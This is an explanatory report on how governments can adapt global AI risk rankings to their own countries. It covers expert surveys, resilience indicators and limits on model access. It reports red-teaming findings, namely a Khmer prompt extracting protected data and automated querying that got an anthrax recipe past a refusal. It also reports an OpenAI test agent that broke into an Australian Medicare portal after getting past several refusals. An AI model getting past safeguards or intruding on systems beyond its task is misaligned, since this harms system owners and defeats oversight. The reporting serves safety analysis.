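A Delphi study is an expert survey in several anonymous rounds. The experts answer alone, then see how the others answered and why, and may revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group. Exchanging reasons also clears up misunderstandings. If one expert thinks "catastrophic" means a bankrupt company and another thinks it means a million deaths, they can discover the difference in the second round.

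In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues report a Delphi study with three rounds:

1. In September 2025, the experts rated the risks and could add their reasons.
2. In October, they saw charts of everyone's ratings together with the comments, without names, and could revise their own ratings.
3. In November, they did the same with the results of the second round.

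From the second round on, each expert's questionnaire already contained their earlier answers. This saved time but made it easy to leave answers unchanged. The example screens in the appendix show an AI-written summary of the experts' comments, with the full comments underneath, so the AI model had some influence on how the experts encountered one another's arguments.

More rounds of a Delphi study don't produce new evidence. If nobody knows how likely a disaster is, the study can at best describe that ignorance more accurately.

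### Who took part

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. The team wrote to people in a database of conference participants and authors, asked those people to suggest colleagues, approached professional networks and let anyone apply through a public form. Applicants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The response rate is known for the first two channels, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds. If the 58 who dropped out were less worried than those who stayed, the final averages are too high.

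Apart from one general question about their main concerns, the experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. The number of raters therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

Of the 211 experts whose region the study recorded, 167 were from North America or Europe, only three from Latin America and two from Africa. Of the 227 whose employer it recorded, nine worked for frontier AI companies and 12 for governments. Most of the panel probably had little more technical access to unreleased models than an Australian government official has.

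### The severity scale and the two scenarios

The panel rated the 24 risk types in the MIT AI Risk Repository. For each type, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
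| 2, minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference |
| 3, substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Global collapse of democracy |

An expert who puts 20 points on catastrophic, 30 on severe, 30 on substantial and 20 on minor gives an average severity of (20 × 5 + 30 × 4 + 30 × 3 + 20 × 2) / 100 = 3.5, almost the same as the score of the risks at the top of the final ranking.

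The scale has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. The team originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion but raised it after test participants objected because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year. Different kinds of harm are also hard to equate. The scale counts a loss of $100 billion the same as a million deaths, which values a life at $100,000. Governments of rich countries typically use values in the millions when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. An expert who gives a risk a 15% chance of catastrophe may therefore be thinking of an expensive financial crash in which nobody dies.

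The Delphi study's thresholds apply to harm across the whole world. A disaster that killed a million people, spread across countries in proportion to population, would kill about 3,400 Australians and count as catastrophic in both the Delphi study and the Australian survey in the previous section. But an attack that killed 2,000 people in Australia and nobody elsewhere would be catastrophic in the survey and only severe in the Delphi study.

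Experts filled in the scale twice, once for each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team deliberately kept both descriptions short, and accepts that one expert may have imagined a strict licensing law where another imagined a voluntary code.

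### The five most severe risks

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
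| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether through misuse, an accident or a system that pursues the wrong goals. "Competitive dynamics" is the danger that companies or states will release unsafe systems because they are racing each other. As in the Australian survey, the categories overlap. For example, AI help with a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

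Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, so their order means very little. A ministry would do better to treat them as one top group. Ranking the risks by the chance of catastrophe instead would move competitive dynamics down to fourth.

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The last two are not in the table, which lists the risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, but they matter to planners because the experts expected a sizeable danger to remain after affordable mitigations.

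Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 percentages into one chance of catastrophe, because they never asked about the combined chance and the risks are probably linked. The combined chance depends on how closely the risks are linked. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If all the catastrophes could only happen together, it would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%.

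### How far to trust the percentages

The interval of 16.9% to 26.4% shows only how much the average might have moved if the team had drawn a different group of similar experts. If people who study AI risk are generally too pessimistic, a panel ten times as large would narrow the interval without removing that bias.

The experts' estimates may be too pessimistic. The experts specialise in AI risk and have no record of accurate forecasts, and earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. Worried people may also be more willing to answer a long survey about AI risk, and the experts each rated the fields they had chosen to study. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They describe their figures as broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose standard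 that both 2.2% and 21.5% would meet. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for far worse disasters, such as one that kills 800 million people.

The team did not test for consensus on severity, and found that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. It also did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. A risk can therefore rank near the top even if a government could do nothing about it.

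Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence data collection, analysis or reporting. The bank has some interest in the subject, since the experts rated finance among the three most vulnerable sectors, but the data are public, so anyone can rerun the analysis.

Excessive pessimism distorts the ranking less than the percentages. If the experts overestimated every risk fivefold, the order would stay the same, but the percentages would be useless for comparing AI with floods, because the flood estimates would not be inflated in the same way. A government can reasonably borrow the study's top group of risks, but should not copy its 21.5% figure into a national risk matrix.

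### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The experts also rated seven groups on how vulnerable they are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. AI users and people affected by AI decisions had a median vulnerability of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. The people affected scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility on most risks. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) scored 4 or 5 for responsibility.

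Such a split is normal. Airline passengers can't inspect the engines, so the law makes manufacturers and airlines responsible for them. But passengers can usually count on a regulator with power over the manufacturer, while regulators in a country that only uses AI have weak power over the developer. Dutch patients are in the vulnerable group, but the developer is in California, and the government with the most direct power over it answers to American voters. The developer has less reason to spend money on preventing harm abroad, unless foreign customers or courts make it pay.

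The Dutch government is the only domestic group left with a high responsibility score, but that score is hard to apply to it. The category "governance bodies" includes both the American and Dutch governments. Saeri and colleagues define responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked experts for a single rating covering all three. A government without a frontier developer in its country has the same obligation to its citizens as the American government does, but much less capability to change how a company trains a model. It has more power over the hospitals and banks that build AI into their services than over developers, and the experts gave such organisations moderate to high responsibility for many risks.

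The panel judged information, finance and national security to be the sectors most vulnerable across the risks. Its sector categories were adapted from a North American industry classification. One category combines utilities with shops, transport and warehouses, so an electricity regulator can't tell from the published ratings how vulnerable the experts considered the power grid.

### Comparing the ranking with two earlier ones

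The same panel can rank risks differently depending on the question. When Saeri and colleagues asked all 272 experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation and deliberate disinformation. Overreliance on AI was eighth among these concerns but 20th by severity. Experts rated severity on a fixed scale and only in their own fields, whereas they could pick their top concerns from all 24 risks, using their own idea of what matters.

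The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* in November 2024. The report says that the OECD's expert group on AI futures, which had more than 65 members, identified 38 risks through research, discussion and a survey of its members. It concentrates on ten of these as priorities. The group was already discussing early survey results in September 2023, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024), so some of the opinions behind the list were over a year old when it was published.

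The OECD's summary, *AI's potential futures*, lists ten risks: cyberattacks, manipulation and disinformation, race dynamics, misaligned objectives, concentration of power, failures in critical systems, surveillance, governments' inability to keep up, opaque systems, and inequality. It numbers them but gives no scores, so the numbering does not establish a ranking.

The OECD's list and the Delphi study's top five risks for severity both include cyberattacks, AI races and concentrated power. Both also include false information, but the OECD mainly means deliberate manipulation, while the Delphi category covers falsehoods that AI systems spread by accident. The Delphi study treats deliberate campaigns as a separate risk, which did not reach its top five.

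The OECD's list of ten risks has no separate entry for dangerous capabilities, and its summary doesn't mention biological weapons. Its group disagreed about whether human-level AI is a coherent idea, and some members thought the subject already received too much attention. The planned review of the draft by government delegates may also have favoured risks that all member states recognise. The list also omits environmental harm, which the later panel put among the five risks that would stay above 10%.

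An older comparison, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), shows how much risk ratings depend on who gives them. In October 2023, 118 AI researchers and 396 registered American voters rated 18 scenarios, first for their likelihood within "a decade or two" and then for their impact if they happened. The team emailed 8,000 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and offered them $50 for ten minutes. About 1.5% accepted, so the researchers who took part may be unusually worried or unusually relaxed.

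The voters rated the risks as more likely and more harmful than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for harm. But both groups rated civilisational collapse and extinction as much less likely than economic or ethical problems, and greater in impact. Voters were especially worried about terrorist misuse.

| | Delphi study | OECD list | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 272 AI risk specialists | A group of over 65 AI experts | 118 AI researchers and 396 US voters |
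| Period | Five years | No fixed period | Ten to 20 years |
| What they judged | The chance of each level of harm | Which risks deserve priority | Likelihood and impact, separately |
| Result | 24 scored risks with a close top group | Ten risks without scores | Extreme scenarios unlikely but very harmful |

Some of the apparent conflict between expert estimates comes from differences in the experts' professions and in the outcomes they consider. A machine-learning researcher who considered extinction unlikely in 2023 doesn't contradict a risk specialist who gives dangerous capabilities a 20% chance of catastrophe, because the specialist's catastrophe could be a $100 billion loss.

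Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest using separate questions about likelihood and impact to decide what to investigate. If two groups disagree about likelihood, they should look into the causes of the risk, and if they disagree about impact, they should trace what would happen afterwards. A government without technical access is better placed to trace the consequences than to investigate the causes.

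### Indicators for a country's own situation

To adjust a global ranking to its own country, a government needs to describe how that country differs from others. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with three groups of indicators, a method adapted from disaster research. Vulnerability means the background conditions that make a society easier to harm. Coping capacity is what the society has available to respond and recover right after a shock. Adaptive capacity covers the policies that reduce the risk over the following years.

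They tried the framework on Australia for two kinds of attack. The table gives a selection of what they found.

| Group | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 30.5% of businesses with ten or more staff suffered attacks; the OECD average is 19.5% | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people; the OECD average is 4.6 |
| Coping capacity | A national response centre works around the clock | Full marks for real-time disease surveillance, but only two of six surveyed Queensland hospitals had trained for such attacks in the past year |
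| Adaptive capacity | Only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024 | No duty to screen orders for made-to-order DNA |

Scores can come from questionnaires for officials or outside experts, from statistics, or from a mixture. Officials who assess their own ministry may be tempted to score it generously. The result can be a total score or a label such as "high readiness". Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate a total for Australia because they had neither a definition of adequate resilience nor comparable data for other countries. They describe this lack of a baseline as the main difficulty. Without one, they could say that Australia might improve its medical stockpiles and its government's cybersecurity, but not whether it was well or badly prepared overall.

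Some indicators are weak. One uses the number of software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as a proxy for the number of cybersecurity professionals. Another is a B− that "CLAUDE", presumably Anthropic's AI model, gave Australia's emergency health plan when assessing it against a NATO standard. International indices can also make a country look better than it is. Australia was in the top tier of a global cybersecurity index in the same year that 85% of its government bodies fell short of their own rules.

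Two of the four authors contributed while working at Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub. A framework that directs attention to society's preparedness suits companies that want less attention on their products, but Gandhi and colleagues present it as a complement to testing the models.

The framework leaves out loss of control because researchers haven't yet defined what a society would need to withstand it. So it can't correct the ranking for that risk, which is one of those governments have the least evidence about.

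### A worked example with invented numbers

Gandhi and colleagues offer no formula for turning indicators into a corrected ranking. A simple method is to take the expected loss in an average country and multiply it by one number for each group of indicators. A country that is average on a group gets a 1, while a 2 doubles the expected loss and a 0.5 halves it. Starting from an average country avoids counting vulnerability twice, because experts who estimate global harm have already assumed some typical level of preparedness.

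All the numbers in this example are invented. Countries A and B have ten million people each. Global experts expect an AI-assisted cyberattack and an AI-assisted disease outbreak to each cost an average country of that size $200 million over five years, so they rank the two risks equally. Country A does nearly everything online and has good hospitals. Country B still uses a lot of cash and has few hospital beds.

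| | Vulnerability | Coping | Adaptive | Combined | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, cyberattack | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.2 | $240 million |
| Country A, outbreak | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | $80 million |
| Country B, cyberattack | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | $120 million |
| Country B, outbreak | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.4 | $480 million |

Country A should prioritise cyberattacks and Country B should prioritise outbreaks, although both face the same hazard. Errors in the global estimates would reverse Country A's order only if the experts had underestimated outbreaks more than threefold relative to cyberattacks, and Country B's only if they had underestimated cyberattacks more than fourfold relative to outbreaks.

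The multipliers are the weaker part of the calculation. Nobody has shown that a country with twice as many online payments loses twice as much in a cyberattack. The choice of indicator can also change which risk ranks first, as it does with the real Australian figures. Dividing Australia's share of attacked businesses by the OECD average gives a cyber multiplier of 30.5 / 19.5 = 1.6. Using hospital beds, the multiplier for biological attacks is 4.6 / 2.5 = 1.8, which would put them ahead of cyberattacks if the global estimates were equal. But Gandhi and colleagues also list infant mortality as a measure of the population's health, and Australia's rate is 3.2 deaths per 1,000 births, below the average of 4.0. With that indicator, the multiplier for biological attacks falls to 0.8, which would put cyberattacks first.

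Officials should therefore choose the indicators before they see the results, and publish the rankings produced by at least two reasonable choices of indicators. If two risks swap places between those rankings, officials should report them as tied.

### Failures in local languages

The method assumes that the hazard is the same everywhere. Evidence from Asia suggests that this is only partly true, because a model's safeguards can depend on the user's language.

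In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence organised a red-teaming exercise, in which people look for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail. In the in-person part, 54 experts from nine Asian countries tested four AI models for cultural bias, in English and in a regional language. They behaved like ordinary users instead of attackers. Trained reviewers confirmed 1,335 failures, 69.4% of them in regional languages and the rest in English, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). In 86.1% of the cases, a single question was enough to produce the failure.

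These percentages are shares of the confirmed failures, not failure rates. Participants may have been better at provoking biased answers in the language they speak at home, which IMDA accepts as part of the explanation. The models tested are two years old. The exercise is good evidence that safeguards tested in English may not work as well in Hindi or Thai, but it doesn't reliably show how large the gap is today.

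A second exercise, with over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, tested whether simulated AI applications would reveal protected data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that one participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract the data from an application in English, while one simple question in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, extracted it immediately. This is a single striking case, but the full results show the same pattern, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*.

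The effect on a national ranking depends on the kind of harm. Bad advice in Khmer mostly hurts people who speak Khmer, so Cambodia should raise its estimate for unreliable systems above the global one. Weak Khmer-language safeguards against misuse are a problem for every country, since an attacker anywhere can type a request in Khmer.

A catalogue can also miss harms that are recognised in a particular society. When IMDA asked participants from each country for their main concerns about bias, India's group named caste and South Korea's named physical appearance, neither of which was among the nine standard categories. India's national AI programme plans a similar exercise in other Indian languages as well as Hindi.

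### Weak institutions and single suppliers

A global average of experts' answers hides harms that are severe only in some places. A fake recording of a candidate, for example, may do little damage where voters trust the electoral commission and newspapers check it within hours, but could start riots elsewhere. One expert in the Delphi study made this point about toxic content, and expected severe but local effects during elections and conflicts in places with weaker institutions. The problem is worse when only two of the 211 experts with a recorded region are from Africa. Reweighting the answers by population would not help much, because Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people and each of those two experts would have to count as about 20.

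Gandhi and colleagues' indicators include rough measures of state capacity, such as tax revenue as a share of the economy and the impartiality of public services. For cyber risks, the working paper *The Impact of AI on National Cybersecurity Capacity* draws on expert consultations about how national conditions affect readiness. It is part of a project to develop a readiness measure for individual countries.

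Dependence on a single supplier is also easy to overlook in a global ranking. The Delphi study includes concentrated power and people's overreliance on AI, but none of its 24 categories covers a country suddenly losing a service. The OECD comes closer because, under concentration of power, it mentions dependence on a few companies.

Gandhi and colleagues point out that Australia has already had two such shocks from foreign technology companies. In 2021, Facebook blocked Australian news for eight days and disrupted public health messages during the pandemic. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted banks, airlines and police, and cost the country more than AU$1 billion. Neither was a failure of advanced AI, but the CrowdStrike outage cost more than 50 times the AU$20 million that counted as moderate harm in the Australian survey. A country that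 runs its public services on one foreign model should add this risk to the list it takes from international experts and estimate it from its own records of past outages.

A small domestic panel could supply the other corrections. Saeri and colleagues treated ten ratings per risk as the minimum for a stable result. Even a small country can gather that many if it asks its panel whether a given failure would do more or less damage at home than in an average country, by roughly what factor, and why. This is easier than estimating the chance of a global catastrophe, and hospital managers, election officials and speakers of minority languages can do it without technical knowledge of AI models.

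## What people without access to the models can and cannot judge

A hospital manager or an election official can help adjust a global ranking of AI risks without knowing how an AI model works. But a national risk assessment also includes questions that neither can answer, such as whether a new model can break into hospital software. Officials need to know which questions require access to the model, and how far to trust people who answer them without it.

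### Sorting the questions by the knowledge they need

The question "How likely are criminals to shut down our hospitals with AI next year, and how bad would it be?" combines at least five separate questions.

| Question | Who can answer it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model break into common hospital software? | Technical testers | The model, preferably with its safeguards off |
| Would its safeguards stop criminals from using it? | Technical testers | Thousands of attempts to get round them |
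| Do criminals want to attack these hospitals? | Police and intelligence services | Past cases and current intelligence |
| How many hospitals could they reach, and how long could each work on paper? | Hospital managers, IT staff and nurses | Inventories and drills |
| How many cancelled operations would people accept to save money on backups? | Patients, citizens and their representatives | An honest account of the options |

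Assessors can ask local people conditional questions about the effects of an event and get estimates of its likelihood from someone else. For example, a nurse doesn't know whether an attack will happen, but she knows which operations her ward would cancel if it lost its records for a week.

Local people can be wrong too. A hospital manager may trust a backup that nobody has tested, or may not know that the triage software runs on an American model. But the hospital can test the backup and ask the supplier about the model, while Dutch officials cannot check a claim about an unreleased model in California as easily.

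### What each level of access can establish

| Level of access | What it can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public use, through a chat window | What ordinary users see, including mistakes in local languages | Rare failures, and anything about unreleased models |
| Programming interface, through which software sends requests | How often a released model fails over thousands of attempts | What it could do without safeguards |
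| Testing before release | New abilities, before customers and criminals get them | How people will use the model |
| Testing with safeguards off | What the model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse | How well the safeguards work, and how much harm would follow |
| Internal documents | How the developer trained the model, what its own tests found and which incidents it recorded | Whatever the developer missed or did not write down |

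The difference between the first two levels is larger than it looks. If each harmful question has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a model's safeguards, an official who types in 50 has a 95% chance of seeing only refusals, while an attacker whose software sends 5,000 has a 99% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Testers at the British AI Security Institute work much like that attacker. According to a New York Times report printed by The Indian Express, four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax, and the chatbot refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and obtained a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

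Testing with safeguards off can show whether a model can provide useful information about a pathogen. If the model gives no useful answer with safeguards on, testers can't tell whether it lacks the information or the safeguards blocked it. If it has the information, the country's protection from this risk depends entirely on safeguards that someone may soon break.

Even the British institute, with about 100 employees and £360 million of government money, does not get full access. Developers give it no information about how they train their models.

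### Who could test Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. It gave access to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other, unnamed organisations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. According to Business Today's *Why Anthropic’s Claude Mythos could become a major security risk?*, the US National Security Agency reportedly had access too.

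The New York Times described the British institute as the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. If so, the institutes of Australia, Canada, India and Singapore did not receive it.

Other evidence from April fits this claim. Politico asked officials at eight European cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic. Those talks gave the BSI some insight into how the model worked, but no chance to test it. Outsiders can't fully confirm the claim because most of the participants were unnamed. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) repeated the claim in June without a source, so it adds little evidence. A later Bloomberg article, carried by Business Standard as *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), used the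 weaker phrase "among the first". The claim is probably right for April, but it was out of date by September.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| April | The British institute tests Mythos Preview and publishes its assessment six days after the announcement |
| 1 June | The European Commission confirms that Anthropic has offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Mid-June | After an American export order, ENISA learns that it can't have access after all |
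| 10 September | ENISA is testing Mythos 5, but neither it nor the British institute has the newer Mythos 5.1 |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House wants new models kept from the British institute until American agencies have tested them |
| October | Washington reverses that policy |

Access therefore widened, but with interruptions. When ENISA lost its invitation, some of the roughly 200 organisations then in Anthropic's programme could still use Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. The restriction on the British institute was also incomplete. Its director told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to a letter quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

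The British institute has no legal power to demand a model. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the September interruption at 17 days and concludes that the institute can no longer take its access for granted. When Bloomberg asked the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, how long the October agreement would last, he said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

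### What other governments and regulators relied on

The most useful substitute for access was the British institute's public assessment. It confirmed that Mythos Preview was much better at cyberattacks than earlier models, but couldn't establish whether the model could break into well-defended systems. That was the most important question for a central bank, because large banks spend heavily on defending their systems.

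The Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority discussed the threat with a technical agency, the National Cyber Security Centre, and the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called on regulators worldwide to evaluate it quickly. Anthropic then promised British banks access to the model, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK banks*. It also allowed participants to share what they found with regulators, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. A financial regulator could therefore learn about the model from the banks it supervises, although banks have good reason to understate their own weaknesses.

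Other governments relied on advice that applies to almost any attacker. Australia's Department of Home Affairs told government bodies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The official summary, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* (2026), warns that frontier AI makes known flaws, outdated systems and careless security more dangerous. Cyber Daily reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, similarly advised closing unnecessary routes into systems, installing security updates faster, dealing with old systems, controlling who can log in and rehearsing for incidents. NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* recommends much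 the same.

This advice is sound, and any competent IT department could follow it without having seen Mythos. But the Australian advisory also assumes that frontier AI shortens attacks from days to hours. The government couldn't have learned this from an inventory of Australian computers, so it must have relied on people who had tested models or seen real attacks. Australian officials could choose the right measures without access to the models, but they needed technical evidence to judge how urgent those measures were, including whether weekly security updates were fast enough.

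### The OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early morning on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency's site, it found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without an account or password.

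Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

| Delay, in Australian time | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record of 12 August | 54 days | Better monitoring by OpenAI or by Services Australia, which runs the portal |
| From that record to OpenAI's email on 10 September | 29 days | A legal deadline for reporting |
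| From the email to word reaching the Prime Minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute on 19 September | 9 days | A known government contact for such reports |

OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August and may have done so earlier, so 29 to 54 days passed between discovery and notification. The company said it spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then wrote to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the email a day and a half later.

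The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the most severe, according to Fortune (2026). A similar rule in Australia, running from 12 August, would have cut only 14 of the 92 days under the 15-day limit, or 27 under the two-day limit. It would not have affected the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently didn't know either.

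The government's own systems did not detect the break-in. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed before a parliamentary inquiry that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. The flaw stayed open for 88 days, until Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, and a criminal could also have used it during that time.

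Officials could have known that the portal was outdated without any access to OpenAI's models, because an inventory of old systems would have listed it. The minister responsible has since asked staff to move its data to a better-protected platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Kwon described the attack as "not super-sophisticated". But officials could not have learned from local knowledge that an American company was testing an agent without safeguards on the open internet.

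The first internal briefings rated the incident as low impact. That was fair for the portal, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. For a national risk assessment, it matters more that an agent with a harmless task got past several refusals in order to complete it, and that this could happen again on a more sensitive system. Services Australia had not consulted the AI Safety Institute, which might have pointed this out, until a minister's adviser asked about it on 19 September.

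The company deserves some credit for searching the records of billions of agent runs for misbehaviour, notifying more than 100 organisations worldwide and admitting that it should have done so sooner. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it knew of no such incidents on Australian government sites. How reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly Anthropic searched, which Australian officials can't easily check.

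Australian officials could check only part of OpenAI's account. Services Australia searched its own logs to see whether the agent had done more than the company reported. Governments should check their own logs routinely, because they are among the few pieces of evidence about a foreign model that its developer doesn't control.

In November, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One is to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents. This is a weaker commitment than the headline of Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) suggests.

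Developers' reports can also overstate what a model can do. When Anthropic announced that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, it was admitting a danger but also advertising the product to companies with software to protect. The British tests mattered because they confirmed part of the claim and were run by people who weren't selling the model.

### Judging from products already seen

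People without access to the models tend to judge AI by the products they have used, though each experience shows only how one product performed at the time. An official whose chatbot invented a court ruling last year may conclude that warnings about AI cyberattacks are exaggerated. Another official, impressed by a fluent answer, may think the same chatbot can run a benefits office.

Using the chatbots in Australian government offices gives people no experience of systems like those in the Medicare and Mythos cases. The Medicare case involved an internal agent without the usual safeguards, and the Mythos case involved a model that the public could not use. Panel organisers can reduce the resulting errors in judgement by showing participants recent test results for the strongest models, and by asking when each person last used one and for what.

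### When agreement comes from a shared source

Suppose ministries in ten countries conclude that Mythos is a serious threat, and all of them cite the British institute's assessment. Their conclusions all rest on one set of tests, though a reader may see ten expert bodies in agreement. If the British testers had made a mistake, all ten ministries would have repeated it.

Expert surveys have the same problem in a milder form, because experts read the same papers, attend the same conferences and test the same public models. A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose each of n experts makes an error of the same typical size, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With an error variance of s² for each expert, the variance of the average is

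s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For m fully independent experts, it would be s² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The Australian survey of AI threats had 64 experts. If their errors correlate at 0.3, they carry about as much information as three independent experts (64 / (1 + 63 × 0.3) ≈ 3.2). If a single expert is typically off by 20 percentage points, the average of 64 independent experts would be off by 2.5 points, but with this correlation the average would be off by about 11.

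| Correlation of errors | Effective size of 64 experts | Effective size of 272 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 272 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The last column shows the effect of recruiting as many experts as the international Delphi study did. At a correlation of 0.3, more than quadrupling the panel barely increases its effective size, because that size can never exceed 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3.

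The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for the Australian panel. A government could estimate it for its own experts by also asking them a few dozen questions whose answers will be known within months, such as the best model's score on a particular test. If most of the experts are wrong in the same direction on the same questions, the correlation is high.

Recruiting different kinds of experts helps more than recruiting more of the same kind. Suppose the 64 people come from four groups of 16, say model testers, police officers, hospital IT staff and insurers. If errors correlate at 0.3 within each group but not between groups, each group counts as 16 / 5.5 = 2.9 independent experts, and the four groups count as nearly 12. In practice the groups will share some errors because they all read the news, but they should still do better than 64 AI researchers. This only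 works for questions that all four groups know something about.

### How well experts have predicted AI progress

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction, to forecast several measures of AI progress. When the institute checked four of these measures in 2025, it found that the specialists had given the actual results an average probability of only 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Specialists had put the chance of an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and superforecasters at 2.3%.

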